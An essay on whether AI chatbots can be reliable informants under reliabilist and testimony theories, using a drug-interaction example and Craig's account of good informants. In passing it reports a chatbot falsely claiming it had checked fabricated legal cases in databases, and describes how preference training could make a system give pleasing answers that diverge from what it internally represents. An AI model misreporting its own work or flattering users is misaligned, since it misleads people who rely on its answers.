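# Can AI systems be reliable informants? Reliabilist accounts

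## Reliability, testimony and the question about AI

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Its main idea is that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs, such as looking at a nearby object in good light. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) counts it among the leading theories of justification. Philosophers developed it mainly for human faculties like sight and memory, but it also has to account for the knowledge people gain from testimony, which is what others tell them in speech or writing. Most of what anyone knows about history or medicine comes from testimony. A growing share now comes from AI systems, and it is not obvious what reliabilism requires of them.

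One evening, a woman who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether she can safely take ibuprofen for back pain. She reads that she should avoid regular use because the combination can raise her blood pressure and harm her kidneys. She has no medical training and nobody to ask at that hour, and she believes the answer. It is correct, but that doesn't settle whether she is justified in believing it, or what the chatbot would have to be like for her to be justified.

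Her situation is common. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 29% had asked an AI tool about their physical health in the past year. Only 58% of these users reported later seeing a doctor or other provider about it. Among the users, 69% trusted AI tools at least a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who had not used the tools for this purpose. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report a June survey in which a quarter of adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms. Only 5% of those who used chatbots for health found the information unhelpful. Neither poll is evidence of how often the answers are true, because a user who cannot check an answer may be just as satisfied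 with one that is fluent but false.

### How a language model produces an answer

The program behind the chatbot is a language model, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it computes a probability for every word fragment that could come next. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the computation again until the answer is complete. Developers set the numbers in stages, which Šekrst (2026) traces in full in *Who Put the I in AI?* First, they adjust the model until it predicts well what comes next in an enormous body of text. Then they train it on a much smaller set of chosen example dialogues, from which it learns to answer questions. Next, people or other programs compare or score answers, and the developers adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI lists public internet text and material from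 partners, users and human trainers as training data for its model GPT-5.6. The company also trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward.

This procedure rewards truth mostly indirectly. Prediction training favours text that resembles what people have written, and preference training favours answers that raters like. Training rewards correctness directly only where a grader can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of software. Text that resembles human writing or pleases raters is often true, but only testing can show how often this holds for questions about drug interactions.

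### Process reliabilism

The classic statement of the theory comes from the American philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, started from ways of forming beliefs that everyone regards as bad, among them wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation. They have in common that they produce error a large part of the time, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truth. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable cognitive process, and that a process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. This is process reliabilism. As a ratio:

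reliability of a process = true beliefs it produces ÷ all beliefs it produces

Goldman gives the example of a person who believes he has just seen a mountain goat, either from a glimpse at a great distance or from a good look at 30 yards. Suppose, for illustration, that 96% of beliefs from good looks are true, compared with 60% of beliefs from distant glimpses. The belief from the good look is then better justified, even if there was a goat both times. Goldman set no exact threshold for justification because he considered the ordinary notion vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) places the threshold below 100% but presumably well above 50%, so a justified belief can be false.

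The ratio belongs to a type of process rather than to a single act of believing, so somebody must decide how broadly to describe the type. "Believing a chatbot" and "believing this chatbot about drug interactions" both describe what the woman did, but they may have very different ratios. Goldman admitted that he had no precise rule for choosing, and anyone who measures an AI system's accuracy faces the same choice.

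The other feature is where the process takes place. Goldman confined it, "with some hesitation", to events inside the believer's nervous system, because he took justification to depend on how well a person handles incoming information. On a strict reading, the chatbot is outside the process because it only supplies the input, which the woman then reads and accepts. Yet the ratio still depends on the chatbot, since the same habit of acceptance yields mostly true beliefs only when the answers are mostly true. To assess the AI system itself, a reliabilist therefore has to extend the theory from believers to their sources, which can be done in more than one way.

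### Justified without knowing it

Process reliabilism is an externalist theory. Externalists hold that the facts that make a belief justified may lie beyond anything the believer knows or could discover by reflection, whereas internalists hold that the believer must have some access to them. Goldman's example is a person who learned something from compelling evidence but has since forgotten the evidence. This person can no longer defend the belief, but memory has preserved its justification. Goldman also wanted to allow that animals and young children have justified beliefs, even though they have no views about where their beliefs come from. On an externalist view, the woman with the sore back is justified if accepting this chatbot's answers is in fact a reliable way to form beliefs, though she knows nothing of its training or test results.

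Many philosophers find that too generous. In 1980 Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that he lacks it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. The belief comes from a reliable process, but most people hesitate to call it justified. The woman is in a somewhat better position than Norman, since she has probably used the chatbot before and heard what others think of it. But she may know as little about how reliable it is on drug interactions as Norman knows about his clairvoyance.

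Goldman later replied that people judge such cases from mental lists of processes with good and bad track records, and that clairvoyance resembles items on the bad list. This explains the reaction to Norman without giving up the link between justification and reliability. The reply is harder to apply to chatbots, which are too new to have a settled place on anyone's list. Among users, 69% trust them, compared with 18% of non-users, which suggests that the two groups would judge the woman differently. One version of the reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reliabilism, accepts this difference and makes the truth of "she is justified" depend on the assessor's list.

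Goldman limited his externalism from the start. In his 1979 paper, Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him that his memories of being seven are false. They have invented the story and his memories are sound, but Jones is still wrong to go on believing them. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that, if used, would have led them to drop the belief. If the woman read and ignored a credible report that her chatbot often gets drug interactions wrong, she would lose her justification even if the report was mistaken. It is hard to say which processes count as "available". Goldman asked whether scientific procedures were available to people in pre-scientific ages, and left the answer vague.

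### Testimony

Goldman's paper is about belief in general. A separate debate, dating to the eighteenth century, concerns what a listener needs to believe a speaker. David Hume held that people rightly trust reports only because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid answered that children trust what adults tell them long before they have any such experience, and he took this trust to be a gift of nature that experience later restrains.

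Hume's modern successors are the reductionists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they require a listener to have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The listener must also have no undefeated reason to think the testimony false. Reid's successors, the non-reductionists, keep only the second requirement. They hold that people have a default right to believe what others tell them.

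Reductionists and non-reductionists agree that you may believe a friend who is a dependable sports reporter when she says that your team won last night. They disagree about whether you may believe a stranger who says the same. Reductionists worry about gullibility, because if no positive reasons are necessary, a reader may believe an anonymous blogger as long as nothing seems wrong. Non-reductionists reply that the reductionist standard is too hard to meet. A traveller who asks a passer-by for directions seems justified in following them, and a three-year-old seems justified in believing a parent, though neither has checked the speaker's record. Checking is also harder than it sounds, because people mostly confirm what one person says by asking another.

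The woman's case is hard for both reductionists and non-reductionists. Her positive reasons might include earlier answers that she confirmed, but these were probably more often about recipes or spelling than pharmacology. Favourable reviews and the developer's published test scores are themselves testimony, so a strict reductionist will not accept them as sufficient on their own. A non-reductionist can say that she had no reason for doubt and so could believe the answer, but only if the default right to believe testimony extends to machines. Reid based this right partly on a natural human disposition to tell the truth, which a language model lacks, though its training may have given it a substitute.

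People behave as though the right does extend that far. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that ordinary users treat chatbots as informants, or sources that tell them things, and points out that people argue with chatbots and cite their outputs in discussion. The evidence is partly introspective, and the claim is limited to ordinary conversational use. Even if the claim is true, it describes a habit that users could also have with a machine that deserved no trust.

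Reliabilism alone does not decide between reductionism and non-reductionism about testimony. A reliabilist can hold that the speaker's actual reliability is enough, or also require the listener to have some grasp of it. Goldman later defended a non-reductionist view, which suits an externalist. But the case of Norman, who has no evidence that his clairvoyance is reliable, suggests that the listener does need some grasp of the speaker's reliability.

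### Accuracy and honesty

So far "reliable" has meant "usually right". In daily life the word also suggests sincerity, but sincerity and accuracy don't always go together. Suppose the woman asks a neighbour, who has taken both drugs for years without trouble and sincerely but wrongly tells her they are harmless together. She then asks a shop assistant who also believes the combination is harmless, but who earns more on another painkiller and so dishonestly gives her the correct advice to avoid ibuprofen.

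An AI system is accurate when its outputs match the facts, and honest when they match what it internally represents as true. Training could in principle separate the two. For example, if raters prefer a reassuring answer, the system may learn to give it even when its internal states encode a less welcome one.

The simple ratio counts only accuracy, so by that measure the assistant is more reliable than the neighbour. But Goldman left open whether a process's "tendency" to produce truth means only how often it actually does so, or also how it would perform in other realistic circumstances. On the wider reading the assistant does badly, since the same commission would have led it to give the same warning about a safe product. Honesty matters to a reliabilist because a dishonest source is accurate only as long as its aims happen to coincide with the truth.

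Some philosophers argue that because speakers can lie, testimony needs more support than perception does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* sets out two replies: fake objects can deceive the eye too, and deception is not a real possibility with every speaker, since a speaker could be "a reliable robot lacking freedom". The robot is only a conceptual possibility in that argument, and whether present AI systems resemble it depends on whether training has given them anything like a motive to mislead.

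### Two accounts of a reliable source

There are at least two ways to extend reliabilism from believers to sources. Both draw partly on the philosopher Edward Craig, who asked what an inquirer must be able to detect in an informant to pick out a good one.

On the account of evaluator-relative reliability, a system is reliable only relative to an evaluator, meaning any person or body that has to decide whether to believe it. Reliability depends on the whole route from the system's output to the evaluator's belief, given what the evaluator knows and can check, so the same chatbot can be reliable for a doctor but not for the doctor's patient.

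On the detectability-in-principle account, reliability is a property of the system itself. The system must give mostly true answers to the relevant questions, and it must be possible in principle to show that it does, even if nobody can today. Whether the system counts as reliable therefore does not depend on who is using it.

The accounts can disagree about the woman and her chatbot. If the bar is 90% and the chatbot correctly answers 95 of every 100 questions about drug interactions, it passes the test of detectability in principle, because a trial against pharmacology references could show its accuracy. But the woman reads medical prose badly. She overlooks a qualification or mistakes a term in 20 of the 95 correct answers, and she believes the five wrong ones. Only 75 of her 100 beliefs are then true, so the chatbot is not reliable for her, even though she understood this evening's answer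 perfectly.

The accounts can also disagree in the other direction. A pharmacist might use a weaker chatbot, right 70 times in 100, and accept all the correct answers while recognising 26 of the 30 wrong ones. The pharmacist would end up with 74 beliefs, 70 of them (about 95%) true. This chatbot is a reliable source for the pharmacist, but not on the account of detectability in principle, because no test could reveal reliability that the system itself lacks.

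## Craig's account of the good informant

Both accounts draw on Craig, who asked in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) what people need the concept of knowledge for, rather than what knowledge is. Every known language seems to have a word for knowing, which suggests that the word meets some very general need. *Epistemic Authority in Context* (Cassidy-Brinn, 2011) traces his reasoning about this need. People need true beliefs to survive, but they can get only some of them through their own senses. For the rest they have to ask each other, and some people are better placed to answer than others. Fred, up a tree, is better to ask about the tiger than Mabel, in a cave. A community that relies on shared information therefore needs a way to mark good informants, and Craig hypothesizes that the concept of knowledge serves this purpose.

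Craig told this as a story about a "state of nature", a small community whose members cooperate, talk mostly face to face and differ in their skills. He did not mean it as prehistory, and Queloz (2018), in *Genealogy and Knowledge-First Epistemology*, reads it as a model of human needs, in which the later episodes stand for complications that Craig adds to a simple starting point. Anyone who asks a stranger for directions is at that starting point. She does not know the answer, so she cannot check what the stranger says against the truth and has to judge him by something else. The woman who asked a chatbot about ibuprofen was in the same position.

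### The six conditions

Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, list what such an inquirer wants from an informant on a particular question:

1. The informant is as likely to be right as the inquirer's present needs require.
2. The informant is honest.
3. The informant can bring the inquirer to believe the answer.
4. The inquirer can reach the informant here and now.
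5. The inquirer can understand the informant.
6. The inquirer can detect that this is a good informant on the question.

The list describes a typical good informant. Craig denied that it gives necessary and sufficient conditions, because an inquirer can sometimes get the truth in odd ways. Cassidy-Brinn mentions an informant who lies about a false belief and so says something true. The shop assistant who correctly warned against ibuprofen while believing it harmless did this. An inquirer who understood the whole situation could learn from such a person, but these cases are too rare, and require too much background knowledge, for anyone to look for them.

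Kelp's version of the list, in *A Practical Explication of the Knowledge Rule of Informative Speech Acts* (2013), has no separate entry for honesty and requires instead that the informant in fact tells the inquirer the truth. The shop assistant met that requirement. Meeting it may be enough for an inquirer with a single question, but someone who means to ask again has reason to care about honesty too. Craig also distinguished informants from mere sources of information, such as clocks, and philosophers disagree about which of the two an AI system is. With either, an inquirer can ask whether it is likely to be right and whether she can tell that it is.

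### Indicator properties

The two accounts of a reliable source differ mainly over detectability. The inquirer on the ground cannot see whether Fred's belief about the tiger is true, but she can see that he is at the top of a tree, and people at the top of trees are usually right about approaching tigers. Craig called such a feature "X", and later philosophers call it an indicator property. The inquirer must be able to detect it before she knows the answer to her question, and it must correlate closely and regularly with being right about that question. If the last three villagers to give correct warnings happened to be wearing red, red clothing would still not be an indicator property, because nothing about it makes the next wearer likely to be right.

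The strength of an indicator can be written as a ratio, much like Goldman's:

strength of an indicator = true answers from sources that have it ÷ all answers from sources that have it

If villagers in treetops have answered the question about the tiger 50 times and were right 45 times, being in a treetop has a strength of 90% as an indicator. That figure describes people in treetops as a group, and Fred may be more or less reliable than the group. If he is short-sighted, an inquirer who goes by his position alone will overrate him. How strong the indicator has to be depends on what she stands to lose. As Cassidy-Brinn explains, someone who must decide at once may settle for slightly better than even odds, while someone for whom a mistake would be a disaster needs much better odds.

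An indicator works only for certain questions and certain inquirers. Fred's being in a treetop doesn't show that he knows which berries are poisonous, and a blind villager cannot use this indicator unless somebody tells her where Fred is. People usually combine several indicators, as when they choose whom to ask about an illness.

Craig did not say what kind of feature an indicator must be. It could be a good reason, a causal link to the facts, or a dependable method. MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, doubts that Craig can explain "detectable property" simply enough. The vagueness is useful with unfamiliar sources, since nobody has to settle in advance what marks a good AI informant. But it does not stop a community from adopting a bad mark, or from ignoring good informants who lack the accepted one. Kusch and McKenna agree with the philosopher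 Miranda Fricker that Craig neglected how social categories affect who passes for a good informant. Many people use fluent speech as a mark, but it is a poor one for chatbots, whose false answers can be as fluent as their true ones.

### From "detectable by me" to "detectable by someone"

On the account so far, a good informant is good for one inquirer at one moment, but people don't think of knowledge that way. Kelp repeats Craig's example of Luigi, who has seen where the body is but won't tell. In Cassidy-Brinn's example, Jessica, who speaks only English, asks Kashim, who speaks only Urdu, what time it is. Luigi and Kashim both know the answer, yet neither is a good informant for the person who wants it. Craig explained this difference between knowing and being a good informant by objectivisation, a process in which people gradually make the concept less dependent on any particular inquirer.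 Kusch and McKenna identify four steps in this process.

It begins when people apply the concept to themselves. Someone calls out, "Who knows whether the tiger is near?" and Fred has to consider whether his position makes him the right person to answer. He now looks in himself for the indicator properties that only inquirers had looked for until then.

The required reliability rises when people also start to recommend informants to each other. If Ana sends Ben to Fred, Fred has to be good enough for Ben as well, and Ben may have more at stake than Ana. The more people she sends, the more likely it is that one of them will need a highly reliable informant. At the limit, Fred would have to satisfy anyone. Kelp adds that an inquirer may be asking on behalf of an employer whose purposes neither she nor the informant knows, so it is safest to prepare for the most demanding ones.

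Once recommendations are common, a recommendation itself becomes an indicator of a good informant. Ben may never have seen Fred in his tree, but he can detect that Ana recommends Fred. He will then call Fred a good informant without detecting any of the features that first marked Fred out as one. Kusch and McKenna describe this as a dilution of the original detectability requirement.

The last step comes with group action. Kelp imagines an inquirer who cannot recognise the right informant, does not speak his language and will never be near him, but can employ a detective and an interpreter. Cassidy-Brinn's example is a person who wants her community to include somebody who can dismantle a nuclear missile. She need not be able to identify that expert herself, provided that the right people can. Fricker observes in *Group Testimony?* that an individual may never need to know some things, as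 long as someone in the community knows them when the need arises.

In the state of nature, the inquirer must be able to detect for herself that an informant is reliable on the question. Once people recommend informants to each other and act in groups, it is enough that someone can detect this, provided that person's judgement can reach her or those who act for her. MacBain likewise says that the informant needs a property that someone can detect, even if the inquirer can't.

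The "someone" is still a real person. If Ben relies on Ana's word, Ana on Carl's and Carl on Ben's, none of them has detected anything and the recommendation is only a rumour. Craig's four steps therefore widen the concept from one inquirer to a community, including its future members, since people also plan for later needs. Extending it to merely possible evaluators and methods takes a further step.

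### Three readings of a reliable source

Craig's account can support three different readings of what makes a source reliable. With the same questions and the same bar for "reliable" throughout, they are:

- Detectable here and now: the source is reliable, and this evaluator can detect that it is, with the means at hand.
- Detectable in principle: the source is reliable, and some possible evaluator or some possible means could detect that it is.
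- Bare reliability: the source is reliable, whether or not anything could detect it.

A source that is detectable here and now is also detectable in principle, because whatever an evaluator can actually do is possible. A source that is detectable in principle also has bare reliability, because detectability in principle requires it. Neither inference works in reverse. Mabel cannot see Fred from her cave, so his reliability is not detectable here and now for her, although a villager outside can detect it easily. Bare reliability guarantees detectability in principle only if every reliable source leaves a sign that some possible means could detect.

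Cassidy-Brinn argues, in effect, that every reliable source meets the requirement of detectability. Her examples, taken from Craig, are a milkman who studies in secret and a little girl who usually lies but is telling the truth just now. Nobody can recognise either as a good informant, yet both have knowledge. Cassidy-Brinn reasons that if an informant has a feature that reliably accompanies being right, somebody detects it in some nearby possible situation. Since the requirement then excludes no one, she drops it. This is convincing for the milkman, since a customer might easily have caught him with a book. It is less convincing for a feature that only an instrument nobody has imagined could register. Detecting that feature is logically possible but could not easily have happened, and Cassidy-Brinn's argument conflates the two kinds of possibility. Detectability in principle is a separate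 requirement only if some of these features count as impossible to detect, and its defenders have to say which.

The entailments also hold only if the required level of reliability stays fixed, and objectivisation raises it. Suppose an inquirer is content with an informant who is right 70% of the time, while the common standard, set to suit everyone, is 99%. An informant who is right 80% of the time, and whose reliability she can detect, is good enough for her here and now but fails the common standard. Objectivisation therefore adds informants she cannot detect and removes some who were good enough for her.

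Evaluator-relative reliability is close to detectability here and now, but it also depends on the evaluator's skill at sorting good answers from bad. The weak chatbot could therefore be a reliable source for the pharmacist, although it lacks even bare reliability when the threshold is 90%.

### Dancy's objections

MacBain discusses a 1992 review of Craig's book in which Jonathan Dancy objected to loosening the detectability requirement. Other people may be worse than I am at recognising good informants, and if I rely on their word I take on their mistakes. Dancy thought that either the requirement should not be diluted, and people have to check those who do the recognising, or being recognisable was never part of the concept of a knower. He supported the second option by comparing knowers with doctors. A sick person wants a doctor she can recognise as one, but being recognisable is not part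 of being a doctor.

MacBain replies that a few bad recommendations do not refute Craig, who was not offering a strict definition. He adds that to recommend an informant is to certify that the informant meets a standard high enough for anybody's needs. But a poor judge of informants gives the same certification as a good one. Suppose that 50 of 100 potential informants are good. A careful judge recommends 45 of the good ones and 5 of the others, so 90% of her recommendations are sound. A careless judge recommends 30 of the good ones and 20 of the others, so only 60% are sound. Ben can tell the two judges apart only if he has some indicator of who is good at judging informants. He now has to detect good recommenders instead of good informants. So Dancy is right that somebody has to check the detectors, though a defender of Craig can accept this as a fact about how recommendation works.

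MacBain does not separately answer Dancy's comparison with doctors. The comparison seems correct about knowledge, since the milkman knows things whether or not anyone could tell that he does. It is less persuasive about informants. A hill that no traveller can make out is still a hill, but it is no use as a landmark, because landmarks are for finding the way. "Good informant" is more like "landmark" than "doctor", because people use the concept to decide whom to believe. Dancy's comparison gives a reason to model knowledge on bare reliability, but detectability still matters to anyone choosing a source.

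### Feldman's objections

In a 1997 review essay, Richard Feldman argued that if a person can know something and be unwilling to tell anybody, the concept of a good informant is irrelevant to the concept of a knower. MacBain answers that someone who won't tell me may tell another person, who passes it on. MacBain adds that if the knower tells no one at all, the channels of communication should still be open, even though they are not. The first part of this reply does not apply to a person who tells nobody. The second is doubtful, because a lawyer who keeps a client's secret knows it and ought to keep quiet.

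Craig had a better reply, which Kusch and McKenna endorse. People can have a concept because it meets a need, even if applying it does not meet that need every time. In Cassidy-Brinn's example, people have the concept of a chair because they want to sit down, but a folded chair on top of a bonfire is still a chair. The reply also covers a case from the philosopher Mikkel Gerken, in which someone remarks that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth orbits the Sun, without recommending Galileo to anyone as a source. The drawback is that an inquirer who has found someone who knows may still not have found an informant.

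Feldman's other objection is that the objectivised standard is too high for everyday life. Suppose someone asks me who can tell them where to get the best coffee. If I may recommend only people who are very likely to be right, I will probably recommend nobody, although I know several people who are likely to be right and would be good enough. MacBain replies that people do look for informants who are very likely to be right, and that if I know of none, the problem is the range of people I know, not the standard. This reply overlooks that a colleague who is right about coffee seven times in ten is worth asking, even though the high standard would prevent me from recommending him.

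According to Kusch and McKenna, Craig accepted the tension and thought it helped to explain why scepticism is so hard to shake off, since hardly anyone is reliable enough for every purpose. Cassidy-Brinn prefers to let the standard vary with the concerns of whoever is attributing knowledge. She imagines Joel, who believes that Annie is a redhead, and a president whose decision to go to war depends on the colour of Annie's hair. If Joel has to be reliable enough for that president, he may not count as knowing that Annie is a redhead even when no such decision depends on it.

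Feldman seems to be right that no single threshold of reliability suits all purposes. But a recommender does not have to set one. She can say that her colleague is right about coffee seven times in ten and let the inquirer decide whether that is enough. The rate is the same for everyone, and only the threshold varies. A chatbot that is right about drug interactions 95% of the time may be good enough for a curious student but not for a hospital.

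### An accurate system that nobody can check

Suppose a company builds an AI system to predict what happens to people who take particular pairs of newly invented drugs for 20 years. Its predictions are right 97% of the time, but no current user can confirm this, because nobody has taken the drugs for that long and users have no other way to check.

The system has bare reliability. Its reliability is also detectable in principle, as long as a 20-year clinical trial counts as a possible means of detecting it. But no one, doctor or patient, can detect it here and now. The system might be just as accurate in describing the weather on a particular afternoon 40,000 years ago. If that weather left no trace, though, the system would have only bare reliability about it, unless the "possible means" include having been there.

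Craig's communal standard, "detectable by someone", does not help the system's present users either. A professor of medicine may recommend the system, but neither she nor anyone she could be relying on has detected its accuracy, so her recommendation is no evidence of it. An investigator hired by the users would have no way to detect it either.

Users might turn to the system's record on short-term effects, which doctors can check. A good record there would indicate long-term accuracy only if systems that do well on short-term questions regularly do well on long-term ones, and nobody can yet say whether they do for these drugs. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a novel challenge. Here users also can't rely on one of the oldest strategies, waiting to see who turns out to be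 right, because the wait is 20 years.

Now suppose a rival system is right on only 60% of the same questions but has an equally good record on short-term effects, so that no current user can tell the two apart. Bare reliability and detectability in principle both distinguish them correctly, but a patient who has to decide tonight cannot act on a difference that nobody can detect. If reliability requires detectability here and now, neither system is reliable for her, so she has no more reason to trust the accurate one than its rival. A health ministry deciding whether to pay for the 20-year trial needs to know whether a system may be accurate in a way the trial could reveal. The fact that no one can detect that accuracy today does not count against this possibility.

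## Whether an AI system is more like a speaker or an instrument

Craig distinguished "a person's telling me something" from "my being able to tell something from observation of him" (quoted in Almotahari 2025, *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*). For example, a guest who announces that it is raining has told you so, but if the guest comes in silently with a dripping umbrella, you have to work it out yourself. Miranda Fricker later developed the distinction, and Petruzella's *The Inconsistency Critique* adopts her version, in which informants are "epistemic agents who convey information", whereas a mere source is a state of affairs from which an inquirer may glean it.

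A person can be an informant, who tells others something, or a mere source, from whom others infer it. A thermometer is always a mere source, since people check whether it is accurate but never whether it is honest. A chatbot answers in sentences, as a human informant does, but it is a machine, like the thermometer.

### What depends on the classification

Non-reductionists hold that we may believe speakers by default, while beliefs from instruments usually have to meet a stricter standard. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) describes the two conditions that the philosopher Ernest Sosa sets for such beliefs. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as a run of good results or other people's word. A traveller may follow a stranger's directions without such a basis, but she needs one before relying on a compass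 she found in a drawer.

If the chatbot is an instrument, the woman who asked about ibuprofen needed some reason to think it works for questions about drugs. A reductionist would require positive reasons even if it is a speaker, so the classification matters most to people who accept the default right to trust speakers. Sosa lets the user's reasons for trusting an instrument come from testimony, so a pharmacist's recommendation would be enough. A strict reductionist, who does not let the reasons rest on testimony alone, could therefore require more of her for a speaker than Sosa requires for an instrument.

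Blame also depends on whether an AI system is more like a speaker or an instrument. Ganapini (2021) points out in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots (Research Summary)* that people can hold a speaker responsible for a falsehood but do not, strictly speaking, blame a watch for showing the wrong time.

### Trust and ordinary practice

Wheeler (2020) argues in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* that at least some robots can testify. As Ganapini summarises Wheeler's view, testimony rests on social trust, and its purpose is to create the bonds that hold a community of knowers together. One way to settle whether robots can testify is to observe whether people form relationships with them and describe them as honest or deceitful. Philosophers could do this without first agreeing on whether robots are moral agents. If people do treat robots this way, robots already take part in the bonding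 that testimony requires.

Wheeler also proposes a test of what the machine can do. According to Iizuka, the test requires a testifier to be able to deceive or withhold information, depending on the situation. Iizuka doubted that the chatbots of 2023 could do this. The more clearly a system passes the test, the more reason a user has to wonder whether it is deceiving her now. Passing makes a machine a speaker but does not make it reliable, so Wheeler keeps a separate reliabilist condition, that a belief based on a machine's testimony is justified only if the machine is reliable.

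Petruzella also starts from practice. When a chatbot produces the words "You're right, I was mistaken", users take them as a correction, not just a different output. When its answers are evasive, they get frustrated, as they would with an uncooperative person. Petruzella argues that people who rely on a chatbot's outputs have already given it some standing, so they should either treat the outputs consistently as testimony or explain why they keep pretending that the outputs are testimony. On this view, they need not believe the outputs, but they should evaluate them without prejudice. Petruzella mainly objects to dismissing what AI systems report about themselves. Šekrst applies two conditions from the epistemology of testimony, reference and causation, to such self-reports.

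Developers design chatbots to converse and apologise, and Petruzella counts this as part of the evidence that people treat them as speakers. A thermometer designed to apologise might lead its owners to argue with it, but it would measure temperature no better than before. According to the philosopher Fintan Mallory, users who treat chatbots as speakers are engaged in make-believe, reading the output as if it were meaningful assertion. Magnus notes that Mallory's account leaves open whether anyone ought to believe the output. The habits that Wheeler and Petruzella describe also leave this open.

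### Theories built around people

Most theories of testimony exclude machines. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this to three assumptions: a testifier intends to deliver the testimony, others can assess the testifier as rational and responsible, and people can trust the testifier, not merely rely on it. On the usual view, machines meet none of these conditions. Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", though she grants that a traveller who learns how they work still has a basis for believing them. *Giving Robots a Voice* finds that two of three well-known approaches to testimony tie it to intentional mental states.

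Freiman agrees that machines lack these human characteristics but thinks that the theory needs a category for what they produce, which he calls "AI-testimony". An output belongs to it under three conditions:

- The output states a proposition, or the user can infer one from it.
- An AI system generates the output, and an algorithm delivers it with no other person directly involved.
- The user experiences the output much as she would experience a person's testimony.

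A defibrillator's recorded instructions do not qualify, because people composed them in advance. A text message from your brother that your phone reads aloud does not qualify either. A virtual assistant's answer about vaccine doses does qualify when the assistant puts it together from public health data.

Freiman's full definition adds only that the proposition is true, and then counts the user as having obtained knowledge. Taken literally, this is too generous, because a chatbot's lucky guess would give its user knowledge. A reliabilist would have to add that the system usually gets such questions right. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis, argues more broadly that new categories of this kind do little to solve the important questions, and recommends modelling AI systems as if they were human testifiers. Someone would then choose between two AI systems as she would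 between two human experts, without supposing that either system literally testifies. This works only as far as the systems resemble people in the ways that matter for the choice.

### Where the comparison with human sources breaks down

AI systems differ from human speakers in one respect, which is how people can judge their claims. Magnus considers five ways people decide whether to believe a claim they read online, and argues that each has problems when applied to chatbots.

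People often treat established sources as authorities and believe what they say. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be an authority because it has a model of what people write but no independent model of the world. His example is a 2023 case in which a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that did not exist. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not consult.

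People also use style to judge whether to believe someone. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a language model can learn the style without learning the physics. People also consider whether the content is plausible, but with a chatbot this helps only to rule out absurd answers. A plausible sentence from a person deserves more belief if she asserts it than if she is guessing, and Magnus argues that this difference does not show in a chatbot's output.

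Calibration means testing a source on questions you can already answer before trusting it on others. Magnus asked ChatGPT about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and got fairly good answers. Its answers about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a closely related but obscure idea, were often terrible, and one named Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis in place of Rudner and Douglas. The last method, sampling, is to compare several sources. Magnus argues that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that a user who also consults traditional sources hardly needs the chatbot.

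Magnus's tests used ChatGPT 3.5, and some of this evidence is out of date. A chatbot with access to a legal database can look up cases, which the lawyers' chatbot could not do. The argument about authority is also weaker for a reliabilist, who cares how often the answers are true, whatever kind of model produces them.

The argument about calibration holds up better. A human expert's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the questioner's does, but a chatbot's accuracy can change abruptly from one topic to the next. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time about common drugs and 60% about rare ones. A patient who tests it on the common drugs she knows will overrate it on the rare ones, but an auditor with a set of checked questions about rare drugs will not. The difficulty Magnus describes therefore mainly affects ordinary users working alone.

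### Responsibility and respect

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that even a perfect test record would leave something out. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take responsibility for it, which means being ready to defend the claim with reasons and to act on it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave has not grasped what the words mean. Brandom also imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. The parrot does not grasp that red things are coloured and not green, and nobody can hold it to account.

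Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot assert anything because they cannot be morally responsible, so their outputs give nobody a reason for belief until a person vouches for them. They call this the testimony gap. On their view, a person who vouches for a machine's output and turns out to be wrong cannot pass the responsibility back to the machine. Pointing to the output may excuse her mistake, but it does not justify the claim.

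Brandom himself, however, lets a listener infer from a parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, because the squawks and red things reliably go together. A reliable output can therefore be evidence even if it is not testimony. Sparrow and Flenady reply that whoever draws the inference is responsible for it. That is a good account of who is to blame for a mistake, but it does not show that the belief is justified only once somebody accepts the blame. They also concede that a person who vouches for a machine need not understand how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has seen it work reliably over time.

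Almotahari also denies that present language models can assert, but for a different reason. Cooperative speakers respect their listeners by taking the listener's goal into account and acting accordingly. This kind of respect demands respect in return. Almotahari argues that nobody owes respect to a language model, and infers that the model does not respect its listeners in this way. Language models might still transmit knowledge as reliable clocks do, though Almotahari mentions animal signals as a possibly better comparison.

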